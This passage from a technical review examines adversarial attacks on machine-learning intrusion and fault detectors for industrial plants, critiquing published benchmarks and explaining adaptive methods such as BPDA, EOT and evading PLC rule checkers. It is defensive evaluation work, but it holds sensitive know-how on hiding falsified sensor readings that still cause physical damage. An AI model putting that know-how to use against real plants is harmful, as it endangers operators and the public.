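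The adversarially trained models were trained on the same four attacks used to test them. In some cases, they were more accurate on attacked data than on clean data. The researchers attribute this to label leakage, in which an attack's use of the true label leaves a pattern that the model can learn. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these models would perform against a new attack.

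## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

An attack that ignores a defence can fail even though harmful changes to the readings still exist. To measure how much a defence protects, evaluators need an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. They usually assume the attacker knows everything except the random numbers the defence will draw. This is cautious but reasonable for a plant, where contractors and former staff may know how a detector works and the same model may run for years.

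### Gradient masking

Gradient masking is the main reason that ordinary attacks fail against models that are still vulnerable. Take a classifier that rounds each reading x to a grid value q(x) before using it. The gradient that an attack needs is a product:

∂L/∂x = (∂L/∂q) · (∂q/∂x).

q(x) is constant between two rounding boundaries, so the second factor is zero for almost every reading. PGD then has no direction to follow and leaves the readings near their starting points. Accuracy barely drops in the test, but the model is no safer. In the earlier linear example, an aligned shift of 0.06 moved the score by about 1.00 with or without rounding.

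Very confident models can have the same problem. If the raw score for the correct diagnosis exceeds the others by 110, the probabilities of the other diagnoses are around 10⁻⁴⁸. This is smaller than any positive number 32-bit arithmetic can hold, so the software rounds the gradient to zero. The Carlini–Wagner attack avoids this by targeting the difference between the raw scores.

When a defence adds random noise while the model is in use, the gradient is nonzero but changes with every draw of the noise, so a step that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next.

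### Signs that an attack has failed

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe several results that should make an evaluator suspicious.

| Result | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack does more damage than an iterated one | Small steps can reach the same point as one large step, and can then improve on it |
| A transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack | A white-box attacker could run the same transfer attack |
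| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none | A useful gradient should lead to those examples much faster |

The third check ends by removing any limit on the changes. An attack should then always succeed, so failures like those in Flatscher and colleagues' test suggest a weak search.

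These signs can have other causes. PGD may do worse than FGSM because its steps are too large or too few, so the evaluator should rule out bad attack settings before blaming the defence.

In a window of 1,664 readings, random changes mostly cancel out, so a failed random search is very weak evidence that the defence works. Searching is much more informative when the attacker controls few sensors. If the attacker can add a constant offset to each of three sensors, the evaluator can try 11 offsets per sensor, or 1,331 combinations. This test uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.

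### Adapting the attack to each defence

For rounding, the evaluator can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also from Athalye and colleagues. The software runs the model with the real rounding but replaces the rounding with a smooth function when it computes the gradient. The simplest replacement is the identity function, which treats ∂q/∂x as 1:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇_z L(f(z), y))), with z = q(xᵏ).

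This is a good approximation for evenly spread readings, because a small shift moves the rounded values by the same amount on average. It is worse for a steady tank level, where a shift may leave the rounded values unchanged until all the readings cross a rounding boundary together. The evaluator should therefore measure the real loss after every step and keep the best window found, which may not be the last one.

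A moving average already has a useful gradient, so the evaluator only has to include it in the model under attack, without replacing it. A median filter passes the gradient to just one reading at a time, so a moving average of the same length is a reasonable replacement.

For random defences, the evaluator averages the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

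∇ₓ E[L(f(x + n), y)] ≈ (1/M) · Σₘ ∇ₓ L(f(x + nₘ), y).

Suppose one entry of the gradient averages 0.2 but varies between draws with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation is normally distributed, a single draw gives the correct sign 58% of the time. Averaging 25 draws raises this to 84%, and 100 draws to 98%. Gaussian data augmentation adds noise only during training, so an attacker doesn't need to average gradients as they would against randomised smoothing.

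A detector that compares predictions on raw and squeezed windows needs a joint objective. To push the diagnosis to t without setting off the detector, the evaluator can minimise

L(g(x′), t) + L(g(s(x′)), t) + c · max(0, ‖g(x′) − g(s(x′))‖₁ − T),

where T is the alarm threshold and c sets the weight of the last term. The attack succeeds only if the diagnosis is t and the score is below T. The first two terms already do much of the work. If both predictions give t a probability of at least 90%, their disagreement is at most 0.2, well below the threshold of 0.8 used as an example earlier.

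Adversarial training adds no separate component for an attacker to bypass, so the evaluator tests the model with more steps than the training attack used, several restarts, a different loss, and changes that training did not cover, such as a large change to one sensor. If training used FGSM, a PGD test is essential because catastrophic overfitting can leave a model resistant to FGSM but vulnerable to PGD.

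An attack on any of the defences should account for the whole path from raw readings to alarm, including the scaling, the windowing and the alarm rule, because an evaluator who leaves any of these out is testing a different system.

### The record on images

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He and colleagues (2017), showed that an attacker who took feature squeezing into account could evade it with small changes, even when it combined several squeezers. A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six completely and one partially. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two that did not rely on masking.

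Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their own papers, but often did so badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed 13 published defences, most of which their inventors had already tested adaptively. They chose the 13 as instructive examples, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general, but it suggests that an inventor's own adaptive test is weak evidence until someone else has tried to break the defence.

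AI systems can now do part of this testing. In the 2025 benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, one AI agent broke 75% of the defences written as simplified exercises, but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. Newer systems may do better.

### FEVA-ICS: fourteen detectors and a simple attack

Ghosh and colleagues tested 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Their main attack, CorrShift, uses only the detector's alerts, so gradient masking can't stop it.

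CorrShift works on batches of consecutive readings, 60 for SWaT and eight for BATADAL. It raises one sensor's readings by 1% of that sensor's range within the batch. It then shifts every other sensor by 1% of its own range, up or down according to its correlation with the first. It submits the altered batch and counts the errors. After trying every sensor as the starting point, it keeps the version that caused the most errors. The published algorithm adds the shift to the first sensor twice, so that sensor may move by 2%.

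The last column below is calculated from the reported accuracy and recall and the share of attack readings in the data.

| Detector | Data | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Recall, clean | Recall, attacked | Normal readings flagged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | SWaT | 0.985 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 100% |
| Support vector machine | SWaT | 0.960 | 0.121 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 100% |
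| One-class support vector machine | SWaT | 0.960 | 0.124 | 0.69 | 0 | 86% |
| Decision tree | SWaT | 0.847 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | SWaT | 0.844 | 0.502 | 0.85 | 0 | 43% |
| Naive Bayes, adversarially trained | SWaT | 0.844 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 100% |
| Network behind a smoothing filter | SWaT | 0.978 | 0.674 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 37% |
| LSTM autoencoder | SWaT | 0.816 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 100% |
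| LSTM network | SWaT | 0.914 | 0.006 | 0.70 | 0 | 99% |
| Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.997 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 100% |
| Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.683 | 0.002 | 0.51 | 0 | 100% |
| Decision tree, adversarially trained | BATADAL | 0.671 | 0.263 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 75% |
| Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.780 | 0.038 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Kernel regression | BATADAL | 0.702 | 0.001 | 0.63 | 0 | 100% |

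An accuracy of 0 means the detector missed every attack and raised an alarm on every normal reading. Few attackers would want both, so the last two columns are more useful than accuracy. Some of the better results also look worse in those columns. Ghosh and colleagues credit the support vector machine with some remaining robustness, but it flagged every reading, so its accuracy of 0.121 is the share of readings that were attacks. Naive Bayes kept an accuracy of 0.502 while missing every attack.

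The network with the smoothing filter did best. It caught more attack readings than before, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 0.5% to 37%. The researchers suggest that the filter dampened the changes. A simpler explanation may be that the filter covers 101 readings while CorrShift chooses new shifts every 60, so each filtered value mixes shifts from at least two batches. An attacker who knew about the filter could hold the same shifts for several minutes, and smoothing doesn't remove a constant offset. The accuracy of 0.674 therefore doesn't show how well the network would do against an adaptive attack.

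#### The adversarially trained models

Neither adversarially trained model was a deep network, so these results provide little evidence about adversarial training for deep learning. The paper and its appendices don't specify the attack, budget or mix of data used in training.

The naive Bayes results are odd. On clean data, the retrained version has the same accuracy, precision and recall as the original to the last reported digit, although retraining would normally change at least a few predictions. Under attack, the retrained version's accuracy was 0, compared with 0.502 for the original.

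The decision tree was still a poor detector after adversarial training, although its accuracy under attack was 0.263 instead of 0.002. It flagged 37% of attack readings and about 75% of normal ones, so an operator would have done better by reversing its output.

#### How far to trust the zeros

Misclassification of all of roughly 450,000 readings by a random forest is a surprising result for such a simple attack. CorrShift tries only about 25 combinations for each minute of SWaT data, and its budget is close to zero in a quiet minute. The detectors may be extremely fragile, but an error in the test could also explain this. Ghosh and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers can check.

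A real attacker would also find CorrShift hard to use live. It chooses the shift for each minute of readings after seeing the whole minute, and it submits that minute to the detector about 25 times. In a running plant, the first reading is sent before the last one is taken, so the attacker would need a private copy of the detector and a good forecast of the next minute.

#### Substitute models and transfer

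The researchers also ran FGSM and PGD on substitute networks. To build a substitute, the attacker must first estimate how many readings the detector uses at once. For example, if 60 readings produce 57 verdicts and 61 produce 58, the detector uses windows of four readings and moves forward one reading at a time. The researchers then trained up to three increasingly complex networks, stopping when one agreed with the detector more than 95% of the time.

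CorrShift generally did more damage than these transfer attacks. The random forest results show two of the warning signs. One-step FGSM lowered its accuracy to 0.45, while a standard version of PGD lowered it only to 0.68. Cutting the FGSM budget for attack readings from 0.1 to 0.001 lowered recall from 0.76 to 0.71, so the smaller budget hid more attacks. Since a random forest has no gradient to mask, poor transfer from the substitute is a more likely explanation.

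CorrShift examples also transferred between detectors. Those computed against the LSTM network fooled the random forest 90% of the time. Those computed against the SWaT decision tree fooled the convolutional network only 12% of the time, which the researchers present as a limit on transfer between models that handle time differently. However, the exact figure, 0.1214, is also the share of attack readings in the data, so the convolutional network may have missed every attack and raised no false alarms. In that case, an attacker trying to hide would have succeeded completely.

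The tests took between 34 seconds and 60 hours per detector on one workstation, so most operators could afford to run something similar.

### When the false reading must also cause the damage

Kravchik and Shabtai (2019), in *Efficient Cyber Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In their tests, an attacker could usually evade the detector only by giving up the attack's physical effect.

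They selected 18 SWaT attacks that falsify sensor readings and gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. Their first search altered each window separately. This was inadequate because each reading belongs to several windows, and because a false reading looks normal only if the readings before it lead the detector to predict it. They therefore built a larger model that included the windowing and any calculated features, and ran the gradient search on the whole recording at once, which is good practice for an adaptive attack.

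The search hid one tank-draining attack from a detector that monitored only the tank's level, but the attack lost its physical effect when the detector also monitored a second variable. Autoencoders gave the same result. Every search failed when the researchers limited the changes to 0.05 on the scaled inputs.

Failed searches are weaker evidence than successful ones, and there are two specific reasons for doubt here. The first is the alarm rule. The detector raises an alarm only if its error stays above the threshold for a set number of time steps, but the published search stops only when the error is below the threshold. An attacker could let the error exceed the threshold for short periods. An evaluator repeating the test should attack the alarm rule itself and add a term that penalises any loss of the physical effect, such as

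c · Σₜ max(0, h_min − h′ₜ),

where h′ₜ is the false level and h_min is the lowest value that keeps the PLC draining the tank.

Kravchik and Shabtai found that adding random noise to the detector's inputs made evasion even harder, because the noise during the test differed from the noise during the attacker's search for an adversarial input. Averaging over many draws of the noise during the search is meant to solve this problem, but they don't describe doing so, so some of the extra robustness may be gradient masking.

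This result contrasts sharply with CorrShift. A search with full knowledge of the detector failed with changes of 0.05, while a much simpler search reportedly hid every attack from an LSTM autoencoder with changes of about 1% of a sensor's recent range. The detectors and the scaling differ, but it is still hard to see how both results could hold generally. Running both attacks on the same detector would help settle this.

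### Evading rule checkers as well

Many plants have simpler checks alongside any neural network. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, included rule checkers, programs in the PLCs that raise an alarm when the readings break a known relationship. SWaT has 23 such rules. Under one of them, if the level in the first tank is at or below 500 mm, the inlet valve should be open 12 seconds later.

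The attacker is an insider who knows everything about the neural network but can learn only whether data pass or fail the rules. The network is an LSTM that predicts the next readings, and its prediction errors are added to running totals. In the first of its two stages, the attack takes one FGSM step, which changes sensor readings by 1% or 10% and can switch pumps and valves to another state. This step raises the prediction error on normal data and lowers it on attack data.

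This step alone often broke the rules, so the rule checkers caught it easily. The second stage leaves the sensor values unchanged and uses a genetic algorithm to search for pump and valve states that pass. Combinations that fail score zero, and the others score higher if they need smaller changes. The algorithm then combines and randomly alters the best ones until one passes. This is another way to attack two defences together, and it works even though the rule checkers have no gradient.

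The attack lowered the detectors' accuracy by about 50% on average across SWaT and WADI while evading the rule checkers. It is much less clear how well the attack hid real intrusions from the detectors. On SWaT, recall was still 0.84 when the attack altered pumps and valves as well as sensors, and Jia and colleagues report that many of the errors were false alarms. They also found that most pumps and valves had a gradient of zero, so the first stage left them unchanged. An iterated attack, or a direct search over the pump and valve states, might have been more effective.

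The way the researchers labelled the data makes the results harder to interpret. They treated an altered SWaT record as a real attack if a sensor value was outside its permitted range, for example a tank level above 1,100 mm. But a false reading of 1,101 mm doesn't mean the tank is that full. They acknowledge that the larger changes may have pushed some readings past these limits, which could explain why precision and recall were sometimes higher with 10% changes than with 1%.

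Jia and colleagues then trained the detectors on adversarial samples, but this generally did little to help them detect the attacks unless the changes were large. This is probably because large changes leave a pattern that a detector can learn, while small ones look like ordinary variation. Range limits and rule checkers are also most likely to catch large changes, so adversarial training helped least against the small changes that those checks are more likely to miss.

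### What the three threat models assume

| | Ghosh and colleagues | Kravchik and Shabtai | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the detector | Alerts only | Everything | Everything about the network; pass or fail from the rule checkers |
| Signals altered | Sensors | Sensors | Sensors, pumps and valves |
| Size of the changes | About 1% of the range in each batch | Unlimited, then 0.05 | 1% or 10% for sensors; a change of state for pumps and valves |
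| Must the damage continue? | Assumed, not tested | Yes, judged from the altered readings | Judged from permitted ranges |
| Other defences | None | None | Rule checkers |
| Main result | Most detectors failed completely | Evasion usually cost the attacker the damage | Accuracy fell by about half |

In all three studies, the attacker can falsify readings that the PLC uses. But the researchers worked with recorded data, so no PLC reacted to the altered readings. The missing reaction matters little for a 1% shift but a lot for a 10% shift, which could make the PLC switch a pump and change the attack.

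Kravchik and Shabtai's result depends heavily on the PLC and the detector receiving the same values. If the attacker can send a high level to the PLC and a normal one to the detector, the reading that causes the damage no longer has to get past the detector, and the protection they found would mostly disappear. Zizzo and colleagues reported much more successful attacks, but they judged success only by whether the detector raised an alarm, which may explain part of the difference.

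The rule checkers in Jia and colleagues' study made the attack more complicated but did not stop it. However, the attacker in the study could submit data to them as often as necessary. If every failed attempt raised an alarm in the control room, using the genetic algorithm would expose the attacker, unless the attacker had a copy of the rules.

### How often industrial defences face such tests

In their 2026 review of 50 studies, Alsaidlani and colleagues found 28 that tested attacks. Of these, 14 assumed only a white-box attacker, six only a black-box attacker and five only a grey-box one. The other three covered more than one kind, but only one compared white-box and black-box attacks on the same model. Few studies tested anything in a real plant.

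White-box results give an upper bound on a model's vulnerability only if the attack is the strongest possible. The reviewers describe them as a theoretical upper bound because real attackers seldom have white-box access. But if a model's gradients are masked, a white-box FGSM test can make the model look far safer than it is, even against an attacker who can only submit queries.

The review also reports that most studies use static attacks such as FGSM and JSMA, and calls for more adaptive ones. It uses "adaptive" mainly for attacks that change strategy as they run, such as those based on reinforcement learning. It doesn't count how many defences were tested with an attack designed specifically against them. The industrial studies of adversarial training discussed earlier suggest that the number is low. Flatscher and colleagues ran a new white-box attack on each defended model, but Anthi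 and colleagues did not, and neither did Madabhushi and Dewri.

Even without such tests, the gains from adversarial training in the review are modest, at about 4% to 15%. They shrink when the test attack is stronger than the training attack or of a different kind. In one study, a classifier trained with added noise was 92% accurate under moderate changes but only 84–86% when the changes reached 0.2.

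Alsaidlani and colleagues recommend that every study report white-box and black-box success rates, the loss of accuracy at a stated budget, the false-alarm rate on clean data and the computation required on typical plant hardware. For a defended model, the report should also describe how the evaluator adapted the attack, in enough detail for someone else to try a better attack.

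## Comparing the defences on one chemical process

Few studies test several defences on the same plant data. Pozdnyakov and colleagues do so in their Tennessee Eastman benchmark, the source of several figures earlier in this report. Their paper, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Automated Control Systems*, appeared as a preprint in March 2024 and in a journal that May. It covers three networks, six attacks, five defences and one combination of defences. It includes enough figures for readers to check its conclusions, and some of the most impressive figures turn out to be weak evidence.

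### Networks, attacks and budgets

Each network takes a window of 32 time steps and classifies it as normal operation or one of 28 faults. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) treats the window as one long list of numbers and has about 3.5 million parameters. The gated recurrent unit network (GRU) processes the window one step at a time and has about 205,000 parameters. The temporal convolutional network (TCN) applies learned filters along the time axis and has about 152,000 parameters.

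FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are the four white-box attacks. The fifth is a transfer attack, which runs FGSM on a substitute MLP. The sixth moves every reading up or down by ε at random. The budgets range from 0.015 to 0.3 standard deviations, and the same cap applies to DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which normally have no cap. For the invented tank level with a standard deviation of 40 mm, that is 0.6 mm to 12 mm.

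The attacker can alter all 52 variables, including those the controller sets. Few real attackers control that many signals, but a real attacker might well move one by more than 0.3 standard deviations. The only measure is accuracy, which counts every wrong diagnosis the same.

Pozdnyakov and colleagues tuned the defences on the TCN because it was the fastest of the three networks to run, then applied the same settings to the other two. The TCN results are therefore the natural ones to compare.

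### Accuracy without a defence

| Network | Clean | PGD, ε = 0.015 | PGD, ε = 0.15 | PGD, ε = 0.30 | Transfer, ε = 0.30 | Carlini–Wagner, ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GRU | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| TCN | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The undefended TCN loses 35 percentage points at the smallest budget, ε = 0.015, and only another 26 as ε rises to 0.30. It has therefore already failed over most of the tested range, and the first two or three budgets are the most relevant to an engineer worried about shifts of a millimetre or so.

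The undefended MLP's results under PGD look wrong. Its accuracy stays at 0.46 from ε = 0.09 onwards, yet the transfer attack lowers it to 0.31. Both are warning signs of a failed attack, so 0.46 overstates the network's robustness. The MLP trained for 20 epochs, compared with 5 for the GRU and 10 for the TCN, so its predictions may be so confident that many windows have no usable gradient. Poor attack settings could also explain the results, and the paper doesn't give the number of PGD steps. Whatever the cause, PGD is not reliably the strongest attack in this benchmark, so the robust accuracies are best read as upper limits.

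The printed tables also seem to contain errors. For the undefended MLP, the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner results are identical at all eleven budgets shown, which is very unlikely for two different methods. For the MLP with quantisation, accuracy under PGD goes from 0.53 to 0.74 and then to 0.38 as the budget grows, so the 0.74 is probably a misprint. Patterns that hold across several budgets or networks are more reliable than any single figure.

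### The price on clean data

| Defence on the TCN | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM at ε = 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training, FGSM with varied ε | 0.78 |
| Adversarial training, PGD at ε = 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Adversarial training, PGD with varied ε | 0.77 |
| Autoencoder, TCN trained on original data | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder, TCN retrained on its output | 0.77 |
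| Quantisation, 4 levels | 0.76 |
| Quantisation, 32 levels | 0.82 |
| Quantisation, 128 levels | 0.87 |
| Quantisation, 256 levels | 0.90 |
| Combination with 32 levels | 0.79 |
| Combination with 256 levels | 0.89 |

PGD training lowers accuracy without an attack from 0.90 to 0.77, which raises the share of wrong diagnoses from 10% to 23%. The paper doesn't break this loss down by fault. It could be spread across many faults, or the network could have stopped recognising three or four altogether, and the difference would matter a great deal to a plant operator. Gaps of about one point between defences mean little, because the undefended TCN's accuracy has a stated uncertainty of about one point.

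The tables don't include clean accuracy for the other two defences, gradient regularisation and defensive distillation. Under the smallest random changes, the TCN scored 0.79 with regularisation and 0.91 with distillation, so clean accuracy probably falls by about 11 points with regularisation and hardly at all with distillation.

Quantisation to 32 levels lowers the score by eight points, which is a lot if each step is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper doesn't state the range of the grid. If the grid had to stretch from −30 to +30 standard deviations to cover a severe fault, 32 levels would give steps of nearly two standard deviations, and many small faults would vanish. For anyone copying this setting, it is better to choose the range before the number of levels.

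### Why PGD alone gives the wrong ranking

The next table gives the TCN's accuracy at ε = 0.15, which is 6 mm for the invented tank level. Adversarial training uses PGD with varied ε, and quantisation uses 32 levels.

| Defence | PGD | FGSM | Transfer | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | Random | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Adversarial training | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
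| Autoencoder | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Quantisation | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Regularisation | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Distillation | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Combination | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.48 |

Distillation is the best defence against PGD, but it is about as good as no defence when each is judged by the attack that hurts it most. The last column, which shows these worst cases, is the fairer comparison because an attacker who knows the defence will choose the attack that works. Even that column overstates the protection, since an attacker could run all six attacks on each window and keep whichever succeeded.

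At a budget of ε = 0.30, regularisation does worse than no defence under all four white-box attacks. Under Carlini–Wagner, the regularised TCN has an accuracy of 0.05, compared with 0.19 for the undefended one.

### Distillation hides the gradient

In distillation, a temperature T softens the probabilities that the second network, the student, learns to reproduce:

softmax(z, T)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

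where zᵢ is the raw score for state i. Pozdnyakov and colleagues used T = 100. To give one of two states a 95% probability at that temperature, the student needs a gap of about 300 between their raw scores. In the usual version of the method, the finished student then runs at T = 1, where so large a gap makes the gradient round to zero, and FGSM then leaves the window as it was.

The results fit this explanation closely. Accuracy under FGSM stays at 0.87 from ε = 0.06 to 0.30, so a budget five times larger gains the attacker nothing. Random changes lower accuracy to 0.47, while PGD, with the same budget and full knowledge of the network, lowers it only to 0.81. The transfer attack, which uses another network's gradient, lowers it to 0.32. The other two networks show the same gap between PGD and the transfer attack.

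Pozdnyakov and colleagues call distillation a gradient-masking technique and note that other threats remain. But they also describe the FGSM and PGD results as good protection, which is hard to accept when an attacker without access to the network does more than twice as well as one with it. *Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the Python security library SecML-Torch, shows how to get around the masking by running PGD on the difference between raw scores, without the softmax. The benchmark doesn't include that test, which would probably lower the 0.81 sharply.

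### Quantisation and the attacks that stop too early

Quantisation scores 0.77 under Carlini–Wagner and 0.82 under DeepFool, but only 0.39 under FGSM, the simplest gradient attack. Random changes also lower the score more than Carlini–Wagner does, to 0.57. Something is evidently wrong with Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, the two attacks that look for the smallest change.

The likely reason is that both attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where rounding can undo their changes. A larger budget doesn't help an attack that has already stopped, which would explain why accuracy under DeepFool falls by only a point between ε = 0.015 and ε = 0.30. This is an inference from the figures, and rerunning Carlini–Wagner so that it stops further past the boundary would test it.

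The fall in accuracy from 0.82 to 0.39 under FGSM rules out the other obvious explanation, a zero gradient. If the benchmark's attacks had used the true gradient of the rounding, FGSM would have left nearly every reading unchanged and accuracy would have stayed close to 0.82. FGSM must therefore have used a gradient computed some other way. Researchers commonly avoid a zero gradient by ignoring the rounding when they compute it, as *Defensive Quantization* (2019) does for rounding inside a network.

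The usage examples in *FDD Defense*, the benchmark's code library from the Moscow research institute AIRI, support the same conclusion. They build the attack on the undefended classifier, then wrap that classifier in a defence. Such an attack probably skips the rounding when it computes the gradient, which is roughly what an adaptive attack should do. But the examples don't show whether the attack uses the classifier's weights from before or after retraining, so an evaluator who reuses the library should check the source code. If it uses the old weights, the FGSM result is for a transfer attack, and a white-box attack on the retrained classifier might do more damage.

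There is also a problem with the Carlini–Wagner attack as printed. Its objective adds the size of the change to a function

g(x) = ReLU(argmax(y) − argmax(f(x))),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The argmax of the scores is the number of the winning state, not its score. Suppose the true state is fault 5. If the network correctly answers 5, g is zero. If it answers 12, g is also zero, and if it answers 3, g is 2. A correct diagnosis therefore already has the lowest possible value, and the cheapest solution is to change nothing. The attack did lower the undefended TCN's accuracy to 0.31, so the code presumably compares scores, as the original method does. The published formula isn't enough to reproduce the results.

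The choice of attack has already affected advice to users. *AADMIP* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024), the same team's demonstration paper, compares the defences under Carlini–Wagner alone and concludes that quantisation is best at almost every budget, with adversarial training ahead only near ε = 0.1. The full benchmark doesn't support that conclusion, since under a single FGSM step at ε = 0.15 the quantised TCN does only two points better than the undefended one.

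### Free robustness from FGSM training

Training the TCN on equal amounts of clean data and FGSM examples at ε = 0.1 did not reduce its accuracy on clean data, and the network resisted FGSM attacks at the same ε. Pozdnyakov and colleagues report that this training did not protect it at ε = 0.05 or 0.2.

Failure at 0.2 is unsurprising, but failure at 0.05 suggests that the network learned to handle only windows in which every reading has moved by exactly 0.1. This could be catastrophic overfitting, though the paper doesn't use that term or measure the loss at points between the clean window and the full step.

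The clean accuracies fit this reading. Clean accuracy fell to 0.78 when ε varied during FGSM training, or when PGD replaced FGSM at the same ε of 0.1, because the network could no longer rely on one recognisable kind of change. A defence that doesn't lower clean accuracy may still work, but the absence of a drop is a good reason to test it at other perturbation budgets.

### Combining FGSM training with quantisation

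Pozdnyakov and colleagues combined defences because each had a different weakness. FGSM training at a fixed budget kept accuracy on clean data high but worked only near that budget, while quantisation did well against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They hoped a network with both would resist all of these attacks. During training, the software adds an adversarial perturbation to each window and then rounds the result.

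They tried 32 and 256 levels. The final results appear to be for 256, because the combination scores 0.86 with the smallest random changes, higher than the 0.79 the 32-level version reaches on clean data. With 256 levels, values are rounded very little. On a grid from −4 to +4 standard deviations, each step would be 0.03 standard deviations, or about 1.3 mm for the invented tank level. Most of the protection must therefore come from the FGSM training.

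At ε = 0.06, the combination gives the TCN a mean accuracy of 0.78 over the six attacks, slightly above the 0.76 from PGD training, and a clean accuracy 12 points higher than PGD training does. But its lowest accuracy on any of the six attacks is 0.68, under PGD, compared with 0.76 for PGD training.

| Combination under PGD | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.09 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
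| MLP | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GRU | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| TCN | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

According to the paper, the combination protects against most attacks except PGD with large ε, but this seems overstated. The MLP has lost most of its protection by ε = 0.06, which is 2.4 mm for the invented tank level and half the gauge's stated accuracy. It scores only 0.55 under the transfer attack at that ε, so an attacker doesn't need the network's parameters.

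The TCN's accuracy under the transfer attack falls from 0.78 at ε = 0.015 to 0.70 at 0.03, then rises to 0.74 by 0.12, which is another warning sign. FGSM training at ε = 0.1 seems to have made the network robust to large, uniform steps but left it vulnerable to smaller ones, which an attacker could use instead. The rise might also reflect a poor match between the substitute model and the TCN.

The combination still looks promising at very small budgets. At ε = 0.015, no attack in the benchmark lowers the combined TCN's accuracy below 0.78, and its clean accuracy is 0.89. If an attacker really is limited to changes of that size, the combination is more accurate than PGD training on clean data and no less accurate under the attacks tried. Confirming this would require testing with a properly adapted attack. Pozdnyakov and colleagues caution that combinations behave unpredictably and take many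 attempts to tune.

### What remains of the autoencoder and PGD training

The benchmark's autoencoder removes noise from each window before classification. It trains on windows with added noise and learns to restore the originals by minimising the absolute reconstruction error. Retraining the TCN on the restored windows worked better than leaving it unchanged. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe this defence and PGD training as universal, meaning both work against every attack they tried over a wide range of budgets.

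The autoencoder's results deserve some doubt because the attacks that should be weaker did more damage. On the GRU at ε = 0.30, accuracy is 0.74 under PGD, which takes many small steps, but 0.59 under FGSM, which takes one large step, and 0.52 under the transfer attack, which is made without access to the model. PGD probably failed to find a good direction through the autoencoder, so the lower figures are a better guide to its robustness. They are still well above the undefended GRU's. An autoencoder with more than simple linear layers might reduce clean accuracy less, but it would also need its own security test, as Pozdnyakov and colleagues point out.

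PGD training with varied ε is the only defence that shows none of the warning signs. Its accuracy stays between 0.71 and 0.77 for all three networks, under every attack and at every budget. This stability is slightly surprising, because adversarially trained image models lose much of their accuracy under attack. One possible explanation is that the networks no longer recognise the subtle faults but still recognise the obvious ones. That would also account for the loss on clean data. If a fault moves a dozen sensors by several standard deviations each, a change of 0.3 can't hide it. Measuring accuracy for each fault would show whether this explanation is right.

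Alternatively, the test may have been too easy. The defence trained the model on PGD examples over the same range of budgets as the test, and the benchmark doesn't report a run with more steps, several restarts or a different loss. None of its attacks makes a large change to only one or two sensors. The result of 0.75 at ε = 0.15 is the most credible robust accuracy in the benchmark, but it covers only small changes spread over the whole window.

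### Gaussian augmentation and later work

The benchmark did not test Gaussian data augmentation. The closest defence it tested is the autoencoder, but that defence trains a separate network on noisy inputs, not the classifier, so its results don't show how well Gaussian data augmentation would work. The paper also doesn't give the noise level.

Adding that test should not take much work. AIRI's library lets the user choose which attack supplies the examples for adversarial training, and random noise is one of the options. Selecting it would train the classifier on readings randomly shifted up or down by a fixed amount. Drawing the shifts from a normal distribution instead would need a small code change. The library also includes a notebook that reruns the paper's experiments, so the result would be directly comparable with the paper's.

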